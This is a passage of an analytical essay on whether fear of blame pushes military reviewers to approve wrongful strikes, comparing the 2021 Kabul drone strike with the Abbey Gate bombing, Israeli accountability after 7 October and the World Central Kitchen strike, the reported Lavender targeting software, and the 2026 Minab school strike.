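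There are also signs of pressure to get strikes approved. In 2015 American planners prepared an attack on an ISIS car-bomb factory near apartment houses in Hawija, Iraq. Dutch aircraft were to drop the bombs, and the Dutch military would fly only missions with an expected civilian toll of zero. To meet that limit, the planners kept changing the choice of weapons until their model predicted no civilian deaths. The strike set off the factory's explosives, causing a shock wave visible more than 750 feet away, and as many as 70 people died. The planners had identified the factory correctly, so this was not a wrongful strike as defined here.

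## The Kabul airport bombing and the drone strike three days later, 2021

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Abbey Gate, an entrance to Kabul airport. On 29 August an American drone strike, meant to stop a second attack, killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and nine members of his family. The same commanders were in charge at the airport on both days, and Central Command investigated both events. This makes the two events easier to compare than those involving the Stark and the Vincennes, whose captains faced different situations more than a year apart.

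### The open gate

The troops were evacuating people after the Taliban took Kabul. In a briefing on its investigation, U.S. Central Command (2022) said marines at the gate had to work close to the crowd to pick out people with the right papers, pull them out and search them. Evacuees were supposed to pass through a Taliban checkpoint first, but the Taliban turned many away, and American personnel helped others find side routes around it. The investigators thought the bomber had very likely used one of those routes.

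On 25 and 26 August, commanders received at least four vague warnings of an imminent attack at Abbey Gate. After such warnings, the marines took cover or stopped work for a while. About half an hour before the explosion, American and British officers met the Taliban at the gate and discussed, among other things, whether to close it, but it stayed open. People eligible for evacuation were still in the crowd, allies had more to bring in, and commanders remembered 16 August, when a crowd had overrun the airfield. The investigators concluded that nobody at the tactical level could have prevented the attack. They had examined only what US personnel did on the ground, so they did not judge the higher-level decisions that had put marines within arm's reach of an unsearched crowd.

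A Marine sniper, Tyler Vargas-Andrews, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2023 that his team had spotted a man matching the bomber's description and asked for permission to shoot, but did not get it. If he was right, the team was kept from shooting a genuine attacker and 13 Americans died, the kind of outcome a cautious reviewer is expected to fear. General Frank McKenzie, who had led Central Command, denied that his forces had had clear intelligence about the bomber (Shane, 2023, *Former CENTCOM head denies Abbey Gate attack warnings were ignored*). A later military review concluded that the snipers had been watching a different man.

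### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

In the 36 hours before the drone strike, leaders at the airport and in the strike cell, the team that ran the drones from Qatar, received more than 60 reports of imminent threats. McKenzie described these reports at a press conference (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Some conflicted with the drone footage, but a recurring detail was that ISIS-K, the Islamic State's Afghan branch, would use a white Toyota Corolla. That description was a poor way to identify a vehicle because the Corolla is thought to be the most common car on Afghan roads.

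On the morning of 29 August, as many as six drones watched a compound that analysts had linked to ISIS-K. Ahmadi's white Corolla stopped there at 8:52, and the team followed it for the rest of the day. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) draws on 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's first investigation, which the New York Times had sued to obtain. The pages show how the analysts explained their interpretation of what they saw.

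| What the drones showed | How the team read it | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| A man hands over a bag | Contact with ISIS-K | Ahmadi collects his employer's laptop |
| Men load containers into the boot | Explosives | Ahmadi takes water home |
| The car makes stops all over the city | An "erratic route" to avoid cameras | Ahmadi drives colleagues to and from work |
| A man shuts a gate behind the car, and someone runs across the yard | A staging point for the attack | Ahmadi arrives home |

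Genuine intelligence made things worse. At about 11:20, just after Ahmadi and his passengers had unloaded bags and jugs, the team learned that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. Ahmadi and his passengers had unloaded at the aid group's office. According to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, the strike cell apparently did not know this, although American forces had been in Kabul for twenty years.

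At 16:51 Ahmadi backed into a walled courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, the closest he had come all day. McKenzie said the team fired then because the car was stationary, which reduced the danger to bystanders, and because it could have reached the airport boundary within moments. Khan found a further reason in the released pages, where one witness told investigators that personnel were worried about losing the target, even though new intelligence indicated that the airport attack had been postponed until the next day. If that is accurate, the team chose not to wait although it had more time than the word "imminent" implies.

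The missile hit at 16:53. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, later found that a child was visible in the drone video two minutes before the launch. He told reporters that the child was "100% not obvious" and that a viewer would have had to be looking for it, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). He also told the New York Times that two children were visible nine seconds before launch. In the investigation file, excerpted by Airwars (2023), officials noted that trees and a courtyard overhang limited the view. CIA analysts at another location also saw children in video from a CIA drone, but their warning did not reach the strike cell in time. If the team had known a child was in the strike zone, it would most likely have considered a more thorough check, according to The New Zealand Herald.

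Seven of the ten dead were children, the youngest of them a two-year-old named Hayat, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict.

### From "righteous" to "tragic mistake"

Within 20 minutes of the strike, several officials learned that analysts had seen possible civilian casualties. Within three hours, analysts reviewing the video frame by frame had concluded that three children were dead, and an officer told the two senior commanders at the airport, Rear Admiral Peter Vasely and Major General Christopher Donahue. Central Command said that day that it had "no indications" of civilian casualties but was assessing the possibility. The next day, in a briefing carried by CNN (2021), a Pentagon general described the strike as a successful act of self-defence and said that secondary explosions pointed to explosives in the car.

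On 1 September General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that "the procedures were correctly followed and it was a righteous strike", as quoted in CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. The New York Times published its own reconstruction on 10 September. A week later McKenzie called the strike a tragic mistake and said the fireball most likely came from a propane tank behind the car. He said, "I am fully responsible for this strike and its tragic outcome."

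Said then reviewed the case for the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. His team interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved. The public summary, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), blames "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" and finds no violation of law. Said thought the strike team went wrong in tying the intelligence to a particular house and car, according to Roque, in *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*, but he did not fault the intelligence itself. He proposed assigning someone to argue against the team's interpretation. But he thought better communication might have raised more doubts without necessarily preventing the strike.

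Said found the team's conclusion wrong but "not unreasonable". He told reporters that whenever he asked people why they had made a decision, they gave a logical answer. This is a generous test, because people with confirmation bias usually have reasons for their decisions but have stopped looking for reasons against them. Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser, told PBS in *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes* that the strike was negligent because he had seen the same errors repeatedly in other strikes. He would hold senior leaders accountable before the people who pull the trigger. Human Rights Watch argued that the published information did not justify clearing anyone of criminal recklessness or negligence.

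Said left discipline to the chain of command and reminded reporters that commanders could retrain people, fire them or withdraw their credentials. Austin asked McKenzie and General Richard Clarke of Special Operations Command for recommendations. *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (Baldor, 2021) reported that neither general recommended punishment and that Austin agreed in December. The Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, blamed a breakdown in procedure and ruled out negligence, misconduct and poor leadership, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says*.

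General McKenzie, who had accepted full responsibility for the strike in September, helped decide in December that nobody would be punished. Sources differ on who approved the strike. McKenzie told reporters that the commander of the strike cell had the authority to fire, but Roque says Donahue approved the launch. Perhaps both had to agree.

### Five years of inquiries into the bombing

The military is not known to have punished anyone for failing to stop the bomber either.

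| | Abbey Gate bombing | Drone strike |
|---|---|---|
| First official account | A bomber and gunmen | An imminent threat destroyed |
| Main inquiry | 139 people interviewed, 250 exhibits | 29 people interviewed |
| Public disclosure | Long briefing with maps and video | Short summary; video and 66 redacted pages after a lawsuit |
| Later reviews | Central Command, House Republicans, a Pentagon panel | Pentagon inspector general, classified |
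| Known discipline | None | None |

The Kabul cases complicate the claim that blame is unequal. The cases of the Stark and the Vincennes suggested that the Navy punishes officers who hold fire and forgives those who shoot. The two Kabul cases lacked many of the differences between those ships, and neither led to formal penalties. Investigators also excused the people involved in similar terms, finding in both cases that those on the ground had acted reasonably on what they knew.

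The military disclosed much more about the bombing than about the drone strike. After the bombing briefing, a Human Rights Watch researcher wrote in *Where are the Detailed Pentagon Reports* that she had never seen an official Pentagon report on civilian casualties that was as detailed. The military released its video of the drone strike only in January 2022, after the New York Times had sued for it, according to The National Interest's *Pentagon Releases Video of Kabul Air Strike That Killed Ten Civilians* (2022). Secrecy about intelligence sources partly explains the difference. However, the bombing inquiry was also incomplete, since its investigators interviewed no Afghan witnesses.

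Political attention to the bombing has also lasted far longer than attention to the drone strike. In September 2023 Central Command ordered new interviews with service members whom the first investigators had missed (Baldor, 2023, *Pentagon orders new interviews on deadly 2021 Afghan airport attack*). The review that followed upheld the original finding in April 2024. That same month the Pentagon disputed a new report of a firefight after the blast (Shane, 2024, *Pentagon disputes report of firefight following Abbey Gate bombing*). House Republicans then published a 200-page report on the withdrawal that accused the Biden administration of exposing American personnel to lethal threats and largely left out the first Trump administration's role.

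In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, defense secretary in President Trump's second administration, chose the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, to lead a new special review panel on the Afghanistan withdrawal. By April 2026 the panel had gone through more than 9 million documents and interviewed over a dozen senior officers, including a former head of Central Command, according to The Washington Times (2026). On the fifth anniversary of the bombing, Parnell announced that his team had found classified documents hidden in safes and would follow the evidence "to whoever it touches", according to Olay's *Review Panel Continues Its Mission as Pentagon Marks Fifth Anniversary* (2026). He did not reveal what the documents contained, and NOTUS could not establish when the findings would appear (*Pentagon Claims Hegseth’s Afghanistan Withdrawal Probe Found ‘Hidden’ Files*, 2026). So far the panel's work has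 led to upgraded awards for three Marines, described in CBS News' *Pentagon upgrades awards of 3 Marines for "combat heroism"* (2026), but no penalties.

Officers who served at the airport may still see their careers suffer over the bombing, much as the captain of the USS Cole lost his promotion six years after that attack. No comparable effort to find someone at fault for the drone strike is under way. *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022), the only known report on the strike by the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, is classified. But party politics has done much to prolong the effort to assign blame for the bombing. That effort focuses on senior decisions about the withdrawal, so it poses little risk to an analyst in a strike cell.

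The US government also treated the victims' families differently. Hegseth was in the Oval Office, surrounded by relatives of the dead service members, when he announced Parnell's appointment to the panel. Ahmadi's surviving relatives had received no money from the US government by January 2023, although the Pentagon had said it was willing to pay.

When formal punishment is close to zero for both errors, small informal penalties can change the approval threshold, *W* / (*W* + *M*), a lot. If both penalties are 0.1 in the units used earlier, the threshold is 0.5. If years of hearings raise *M* to 0.3, it falls to 0.25, even though no commander has disciplined anyone. The effect might be real, but conscience or a superior's impatience could easily outweigh penalties this small.

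### Why the team fired

The team may have fired because the intelligence had primed them to see a bomber, because they feared for the people at the airport, or because they feared blame for a second massacre. Only the priming is well documented. Said acknowledged that the team could have interpreted the same intelligence as benign. The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) quotes Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies drone strikes, as saying that after the bombing and the president's public warning of another, "everyone is primed to look for another car bomb".

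Some invented numbers show how much priming alone can raise the estimated probability that a target is genuine, *p*. In this example, a white Corolla leaving that compound has a 1 in 50 chance of being the attack car. The team then notices five things: the bag, the loading, the route, the passengers and the man at the gate. If each seems three times as likely from a bomber as from an ordinary driver, the odds rise from 1:49 to 243:49, and *p* rises from 2% to 83%. In fact ordinary drivers do all of these things, and if each is equally likely from a bomber and an ordinary driver, *p* stays at 2%. A reviewer who believes the 83% figure will approve the strike at any threshold below that, even without considering blame.

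The rules had also lowered the threshold for everyone in the strike cell, whatever they privately feared. McKenzie said that the team struck on "reasonable certainty", under self-defence rules. Many other American drone strikes required "near certainty". McKenzie said that later strikes in Afghanistan would probably have to meet a higher standard.

Fear for comrades is a very plausible motive. Said thought it inappropriate to judge the strike without considering the stress and danger that followed the bombing. The strike cell was safe in Qatar, but Donahue and Vasely were at the airport with the troops they might lose. The team's worry about losing sight of the car, even after word of a delay, fits fear for comrades and fear of blame equally well, as does almost everything else the team did.

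No published testimony mentions fear of blame. When the team fired, nobody had yet been blamed for Abbey Gate, and the general who oversaw that inquiry did not receive his orders until 15 September. The team could still have guessed that a second bombing would bring blame. The witnesses' silence about this proves little, because their best defence was that they had sincerely believed in the threat, and they had good reason to stress that instead. A better test would compare how readily the same cell approved doubtful targets before and after 26 August, but the public files cover only the targeting of one car.

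By settling on Ahmadi's car early, the team may also have missed the real threat. On 30 August attackers fired rockets at the airport from a site about 200 metres from the compound where Ahmadi had first stopped, and New York Times journalists identified the launch vehicle as a white Toyota. McKenzie admitted that limited resources had kept the team from tracking anyone else as closely as Ahmadi. A team afraid of missing an attacker therefore had good reason to keep doubting that Ahmadi was one.

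## Israel: the failure of 7 October 2023 and the strikes in Gaza

On 7 October 2023, gunmen led by Hamas, the armed movement that ruled Gaza, broke into southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and abducted about 250. It was the deadliest attack in Israel's history, and the army failed to foresee it or stop it in time. The war that followed has killed more than 73,000 people in Gaza, according to its health ministry, whose figures do not separate civilians from fighters. Israeli intelligence officers have said they approved thousands of machine-nominated targets early in that war. If fear of blame for a missed threat pushes reviewers towards approval, that effect should be easier to find here than among the American crews and strike cells.

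### Resignations and dismissals over 7 October

Most of the generals in charge on 7 October 2023 resigned before anyone dismissed them. The Jerusalem Post lists among those who resigned early chief of staff Herzi Halevi, intelligence chief Aharon Haliva, Southern Command head Yaron Finkelman, Gaza Division commander Avi Rosenfeld, and Yossi Sariel, who ran Unit 8200, the army's electronic intelligence unit. Halevi had the army investigate its own failures and published the results in February 2025. Sammy Turgeman, a retired general, led a further investigation, whose findings came out that November.

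Formal penalties followed on 23 November 2025, when the new chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, removed Haliva, Finkelman and the former head of operations, Oded Basiuk, from reserve duty. All three had already left active service, as Al-Monitor (2025) reported, and The Media Line's *IDF Chief Removes, Censures Senior Commanders in October 7 Accountability Review* describes the step as largely symbolic. Zamir reprimanded other officers. One of them, Shlomi Binder, could stay until the end of his term, according to Ynet's *IDF ousts commanders over Oct. 7*. A member of the security cabinet temporarily blocked the measures, according to the Washington Examiner's *IDF removes and censures officers over failures leading to Oct. 7 attack* (2025).

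The failure of 7 October ended more senior careers than any attack on an American base or ship described earlier. It shows that a missed threat can have severe consequences for generals, though the disaster was also far larger than any of those American cases.

The case of a more junior officer, Lieutenant Colonel A., bears more directly on reviewers. A., whose name the army has withheld, was the Gaza Division's intelligence officer. According to Swan (2026), in *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures*, he allegedly dismissed detailed warnings of the attack as "completely imaginary" and disregarded signs reported by surveillance soldiers at the Nahal Oz base. The Yeshiva World's *SUPREME COURT BACKS DISMISSAL* reported that the Supreme Court rejected A.'s petition after Zamir decided to remove him. The army formally dismissed him in September 2026, though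 he could still appeal to Zamir, according to Ben Kimon (2026), in *IDF formally dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over failures*.

Analysts who misjudged warnings before the attacks on the United States mostly escaped punishment. In Israel, Lieutenant Colonel A. lost his career partly because he disbelieved a report about the enemy, so blame for a missed threat can reach a mid-ranking intelligence officer. But the army dismissed him almost three years after the attack, too late to have influenced anyone who reviewed targets in the autumn of 2023. The warnings he allegedly rejected also described an invasion, and once it had happened, investigators were bound to ask who had known. They have far less reason to ask who removed a single suspected militant from a target list.

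Politicians have so far avoided any comparable reckoning. The prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, promised full accountability in October 2023. Three years later he had repeatedly called for an investigation without establishing one, according to Yonatan (2026), in *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7*. The dispute is about who would choose the members. Netanyahu wants the governing coalition and the opposition to pick half each, whereas the president of the Supreme Court usually appoints the members of a state commission. Zamir had called for a "systemic investigation", Arab News (2025) reported, and Haliva told Zamir that he had taken responsibility and expected a state inquiry. Critics of the government argue that delay will cause evidence to disappear and testimony to become confused, according to Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*.

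### How the army investigates its strikes

If soldiers are suspected of an obvious crime, such as looting or beating a prisoner, Israel's military prosecutors send the case straight to the military police. Deaths in combat are harder to classify, because an attack may have been lawful or the result of a reasonable mistake. Prosecutors refer many of these cases to the General Staff's Fact-Finding and Assessment Mechanism, which the army set up in 2014. According to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, a major general from outside the operational units leads a team with expertise in weapons, intelligence and targeting. Soldiers must cooperate, and Israeli law makes their statements to the team privileged. The team's findings go to the Military Advocate General, the army's chief lawyer, who can close the case, order a criminal investigation or refer the matter to commanders, who can impose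 "command measures", such as a reprimand or removal from a post, without finding that anyone committed a crime.

Two outside groups, the Israeli human rights organisation Yesh Din and the London-based conflict monitor Action on Armed Violence, have tried to count the results.

| What the count covers | Cases | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza incidents referred to the mechanism in almost ten years before October 2023 (Yesh Din) | 664 | 41 criminal investigations, 1 conviction |
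| Gaza incidents referred between October 2023 and summer 2024 (Yesh Din) | At least 1,456 | About 150 assessed by August 2026; 4 criminal investigations |
| Criminal investigations opened since October 2023 without the mechanism (Yesh Din) | At least 72 | 2 convictions, for abusing detainees and for looting |
| Inquiries the army announced between October 2023 and June 2025 (Action on Armed Violence) | 52 | 46 closed without a finding of fault or unresolved |

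The only person convicted in the earlier period was a tank commander who had authorised the shooting of a farmer in 2021. He was sentenced to 30 days of military work, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel’s military ‘justice’ system is working exactly as intended*, written by a Yesh Din employee. Neither of the two convictions from the current war concerns a strike.

The mechanism is also slow. Its guidelines allow 30 days for a first assessment, but by August 2024 it had completed 11 of the 1,456, according to records obtained by Yesh Din and described in Drop Site News' *There Have Only Been 3 Criminal Indictments Against Israeli Soldiers*. At the average pace of the following two years, it would need almost nineteen more years to finish the rest. However, the army did not explain how many of the 1,456 it had followed up, so some may be little more than log entries.

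Action on Armed Violence's 88% figure represents 46 cases, some of which were still unresolved, as Osman explains in *Israel closes 8 in 9 war crime allegations without charges*. The Independent's *88% of Israeli war crimes investigations end without charges, watchdog says* treats them all as closed. An unresolved case may yet lead to a penalty, though AURDIP's *Israel closes 88% of cases of alleged war crimes or abuse* notes that the unresolved ones include the killing of at least 112 people who were queueing for flour in February 2024. Action on Armed Violence also counted only incidents that the army had publicly promised to investigate. These probably attracted more scrutiny than most, so the rate of findings among all strikes is likely to be even lower.

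The army responds that it examines exceptional incidents whenever it suspects a violation of the law, according to Briefly's *Israel closes 88% of cases of alleged war crimes or abuse*. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Israeli military investigations into deaths in Gaza* reports that when the newspaper Haaretz wrote that 57 criminal investigations into deaths in custody had produced no indictment, the army replied that it deals with each suspicion according to the circumstances. Both replies defend the process without addressing the figures.

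Just Security's account offers a better defence. Its author considers the system's basic design sound but takes no position on its performance in this war. According to the account, an investigator who does not understand weapons or enemy tactics will struggle to establish what happened, and soldiers may talk more freely if prosecutors cannot use their words. The second point resembles the American argument that punishment makes people hide mistakes. But Noa Cohen of Yesh Din told Drop Site News that the same confidentiality lets soldiers coordinate their stories before a criminal investigation starts. Just Security also writes that a legal officer advises the team, but a Justice Ministry official wrote in a leaked comment that legal and investigative expertise was supposed to be there and "in practice this doesn't really happen".

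On 19 August 2026 the army announced decisions in five cases. It opened criminal investigations into the killing of five-year-old Hind Rajab, her relatives and two medics sent to save her, and into the killing of 15 medical and rescue workers near Rafah. In both cases troops on the ground had fired at vehicles. The army found no reasonable suspicion of a crime in the other three cases, in which aid workers were killed. In *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab*, Frankel and Magdy (2026) call the two criminal investigations the army's first into troop conduct in Gaza, but Yesh Din's figures include dozens of earlier ones, many of them into deaths in custody.

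An Israeli officer who approves a strike on the wrong person has therefore had almost no chance of a criminal conviction. Indictment counts are not enough to estimate *W*, the personal penalty for approving a wrong target, because they leave out command measures. Officers can lose their posts without ever becoming suspects.

### The World Central Kitchen strike

Officers lost their posts after Israeli drones hit three cars belonging to World Central Kitchen, an American food charity, on 1 April 2024. The strikes killed seven people: an Australian, a Pole, an American-Canadian, three Britons and a Palestinian. Australia sent Mark Binskin, a former head of its armed forces, to examine the Israeli response. His report, the Australian Government's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel’s Response* (2024), draws on 90 minutes of unedited drone video and interviews with the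 Israeli investigators.

The charity had agreed its vehicles and route with the Israeli authorities, but the details never reached the brigade or its drone operators. That evening the operators watched a guard on one of the aid trucks fire into the air. The brigade's fire support commander, a major who directed its strikes, thought Hamas was hijacking the convoy. At a warehouse, two to four armed men moved among the charity's parked cars, and the brigade asked to strike. Higher command refused because the aid trucks were too close. The division commander also prohibited further strikes around humanitarian convoys that night.

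Then the cars drove off. Officers on the brigade staff decided the situation had changed and they could now attack. A drone operator mistakenly believed he had seen someone put a gun into one of the cars, and the charity's logos on the roofs were not visible at night. The first missile hit at about 23:09. Survivors moved to the second car and, after the next missile, to the third. All seven were dead by 23:13.

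The armed men had left in a different car. A second drone followed it north for about three minutes to another warehouse, and the team called off the attack because there was too little time before the men went inside. The men were guards supplied by a local contractor, though Israeli investigators hinted to Binskin that they belonged to Hamas. No account mentions a penalty for letting them go. Fear of missing a gunman also does not explain the strikes well, because the team stopped pursuing the car in which it had seen gunmen.

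The army's investigation took less than 72 hours. The IDF's *Conclusion of the Investigation Into the Incident* (2024) called the strikes a grave mistake and a serious violation of the army's commands and procedures. Halevi removed the major and the brigade's chief of staff, a reserve colonel, from their positions. He reprimanded the brigade commander, the division commander and the head of Southern Command. The division commander received a reprimand even though he had ordered restraint. A formal reprimand is likely to affect an officer's career, according to Binskin, but none of the five left the army because of the decision.

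Finkelman headed Southern Command, so he faced blame for both kinds of error. He received a reprimand for his overall responsibility for a wrongful strike, and he lost his career over the missed threat of 7 October. About 1,200 people died on 7 October and seven in the strike, and Finkelman was closer to the decisions that left the border poorly defended than to a brigade's choice of which cars to strike. His heavier penalty for 7 October can be read as unequal blame, but it may also reflect these differences.

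This strike brought penalties within four days, when most others have brought none in years, partly because of the victims' nationalities. SBS's *Two officers dismissed as Israel admits 'grave mistake' in aid worker killings* connects the unusual speed of the inquiry with its effect on world opinion, and the army briefed ambassadors on the findings. As at Kunduz, a well-known charity had precise records of where its staff had been. But working for an international charity was not enough to ensure a quick response. The army took more than two years to announce decisions on two attacks that killed four staff of Médecins Sans Frontières, and those decisions did not bring criminal investigations either.

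The officers had also broken the army's rules. Binskin was told that firing at the second and third cars violated the rules of engagement, and that any attack in that zone needed the division commander's approval. The army could therefore punish the officers for this without admitting that its rules were too loose.

The penalties have not satisfied the victims' families or the charity. AAP's *Family wants new probe into aid worker deaths in Israel* reports that Binskin found serious errors, made worse by confirmation bias, and that Zomi Frankcom's family asked for a criminal investigation. After the August 2026 decision, the charity's founder, José Andrés, condemned the army's refusal to open a criminal investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* (2026).

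### How Lavender scored people

Human observers picked out the World Central Kitchen cars, but in other strikes software called Lavender reportedly nominated the targets. The main evidence is the journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine, *‘Lavender’* (2024), which is based on accounts from six anonymous intelligence officers who had worked with such systems during the war. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) includes a fuller reply from the army, but it relies on the same six officers and so does not provide independent confirmation.

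Unit 8200 trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software learned which characteristics they shared and looked for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The officers did not reveal which characteristics it used. In a 2021 book about such a machine, Unit 8200's commander gave examples such as belonging to a chat group with a known militant, or changing phones or addresses often.

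People chose the Lavender score above which someone became a target. According to one senior officer, B., a lower cut-off at one stage added police officers and civil defence workers to the list, and at its peak the system produced 37,000 names. The army had used Lavender only as an aid until about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff then checked several hundred of the names by hand, found that 90% were connected with Hamas, and received permission to adopt the system's lists wholesale.

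A 10% error rate would mean 3,700 wrong names on a list of 37,000, but the true figure was probably higher. If 90% of the names had been right, Lavender would have identified 33,300 militants. American and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000, so the list would have had to include every Hamas fighter and at least 3,300 from Islamic Jihad. A broader definition of a Hamas operative could also account for the difference, but only by counting people who did not fight. Lowering the cut-off also adds less certain names, so an error rate measured at a higher cut-off no longer holds.

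After a name came up, the reviewer checked whether the person was a man, usually by listening to a voice. Neither group has women in its military wing, so a woman's voice meant the machine had made a mistake. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and described himself as a stamp of approval. The check could not catch the error he considered most common, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

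The 20 seconds spent on each target seems to have been a choice rather than a limit set by the workload. B. reviewed "dozens" of targets a day. At that pace, 60 targets would have taken him 20 minutes. At five minutes each, they would have taken five hours, which would still have fitted into a working day unless his other duties filled it.

Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, and the air force usually bombed him there. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant. B. recalled that the limit was 15, fell to five and later rose again. The army sometimes accepted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a senior commander. Only strikes on men whom Lavender had marked in error count as wrongful here, and those strikes also killed families.

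It is unclear how long the army worked like this. One officer, E., said that the army bombed junior militants on a large scale only in the first week or two, then stopped to save munitions. That is hard to reconcile with wholesale approval starting after two weeks. Abraham later said in +972 Magazine's *PODCAST TRANSCRIPT* that the voice check and the limit on civilian deaths remained the only supervision for many months.

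### The army's denial

The army rejects most of this. It told +972 Magazine that its software consists of "auxiliary tools" and that an analyst must independently verify every target. It told the Guardian that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", and that the army uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one.

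The last statement conflicts with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science centre. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants, and said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold. He also insisted that people made the final decisions. The New Zealand Herald separately describes Lavender as also assigning a percentage score. It reports that an analyst vets nominations from the Gospel, a related system that proposes buildings and other sites, before a senior officer adds them to the target list.

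Both accounts could be partly true, because the six testimonies mainly concern practice and the army's statements mainly concern the rules. Written rules may have required independent verification while officers treated a man's voice as sufficient. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) suggests that such targeting tools could be a useful starting point if the army employed enough analysts to investigate each recommendation, but warns that collecting data is not the same as analysing it.

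### What the reviewers said about their motives

The officers Abraham quotes gave several reasons for approving targets, but none cited fear of punishment for missing a militant.

Some officers said that once Lavender had marked someone, they were in effect told to treat its decision as an order, with no duty to look at the underlying intelligence. Others described constant pressure to find more targets. "They really shouted at us," B. said. On days when too few people scored high enough, the army lowered the cut-off for attacks. One officer added some 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone at his level.

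Several officers also trusted the software or found it a relief. B. had lost people on 7 October, as had everyone around him, and trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier. Another officer thought checking a junior militant was not worth the time, and accepted that some attacks would be mistakes. A. and D. spoke of revenge.

The testimony quite strongly supports one part of the hypothesis, that reviewers expected little trouble for approving a wrong target. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one said, and there was no policy of zero errors. If commanders accept a share of errors in advance, *W* is close to zero, and even slight displeasure at rejections, *R*, makes approval the safer choice for the reviewer.

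Belief in the 90% figure could have had the same effect without any pressure. In the invented example used throughout, even the most cautious reviewer, who approved only when at least 87% sure, would approve a target they thought was 90% likely to be right. If the army then lowers the cut-off and only 60% of the newly added names are right, a reviewer who still assumes 90% will approve those too, though they would have rejected them with an accurate estimate. Testimony cannot show whether reviewers approved targets out of this kind of trust or out of obedience, which is one reason to look at experiments on people who overrule machines.

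A remark by an officer called C. suggests that *M*, the penalty for rejecting a genuine target, was small. He said that if an attack on a junior target fell through, "you immediately move on to the next target", with another 36,000 waiting. He was talking about attacks called off because too many civilians would die, not because of doubts about the target's identity. Still, people who feared blame for each militant they let go would presumably have cared more when an attack was called off.

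Officers may have worried about blame even though the published accounts don't mention it. Abraham has said that he talks to sources for up to six hours and publishes little of it, because his investigations focus on exposing war crimes, so he might have left out an officer's worry about his career. The military censor also reviews such articles before publication and can remove passages. People who describe their part in killing civilians may also find it easier to talk about orders and shouting than about protecting themselves from blame.

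Fear of blame may have mattered more to the people who set the cut-off than to those who checked voices. In an interview archived by the AI Incident Database, Abraham agreed with the suggestion that someone at a higher level had decided to put more people on the lists and that AI was the only practical way to do it. The generals at that level had just presided over a catastrophe. D. described "hysteria in the professional ranks" after the attack, and B. recalled frustration that the army was not attacking enough. Commanders who expected to lose their posts could well have wanted to show results, and reviewers would have experienced their impatience as *R*.

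But there are other explanations for what the commanders did. The government had set out to destroy Hamas, and that aim alone would create a demand for targets. Abraham also cites remarks by Haliva, the intelligence chief, that 50 Palestinians should die for every Israeli killed on 7 October, which point to retribution. The wish to automate also predated the attack. In a 2021 book, Unit 8200's commander complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, and the unit had used a machine of this kind in fighting that May. The Guardian's sources described target selection in earlier wars as a discussion that ended with a legal adviser's signature, but after 7 October commanders relied more on the machine.

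Israel's military lawyers were better placed than most reviewers to resist pressure from commanders. Unlike their American counterparts, they can bind commanders on questions of law, and they answer to other lawyers instead of the officers they advise. According to an article in Just Security, this should reduce the temptation to tell commanders what they want to hear. Yet A. said that the army's international law department had given sweeping approval for unprecedented numbers of civilian deaths. If he was right, the lawyers' independence was not enough to make them cautious.

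No published account identifies anyone the army blamed for rejecting one of Lavender's nominations or for approving a wrong one. The officers said the only routine reason to reject a name was hearing a woman's voice, so reviewers can have rejected few men whose later attacks could be traced back to that decision.

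## The Minab school strike, 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. That morning, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. The school stood on a site that American staff had listed as a military target for years, whereas the Lavender software used in Gaza reportedly gave reviewers dozens of new names a day. Reviewers have the most time to check targets that have been listed for years, and the least reason to fear blame for rejecting them.

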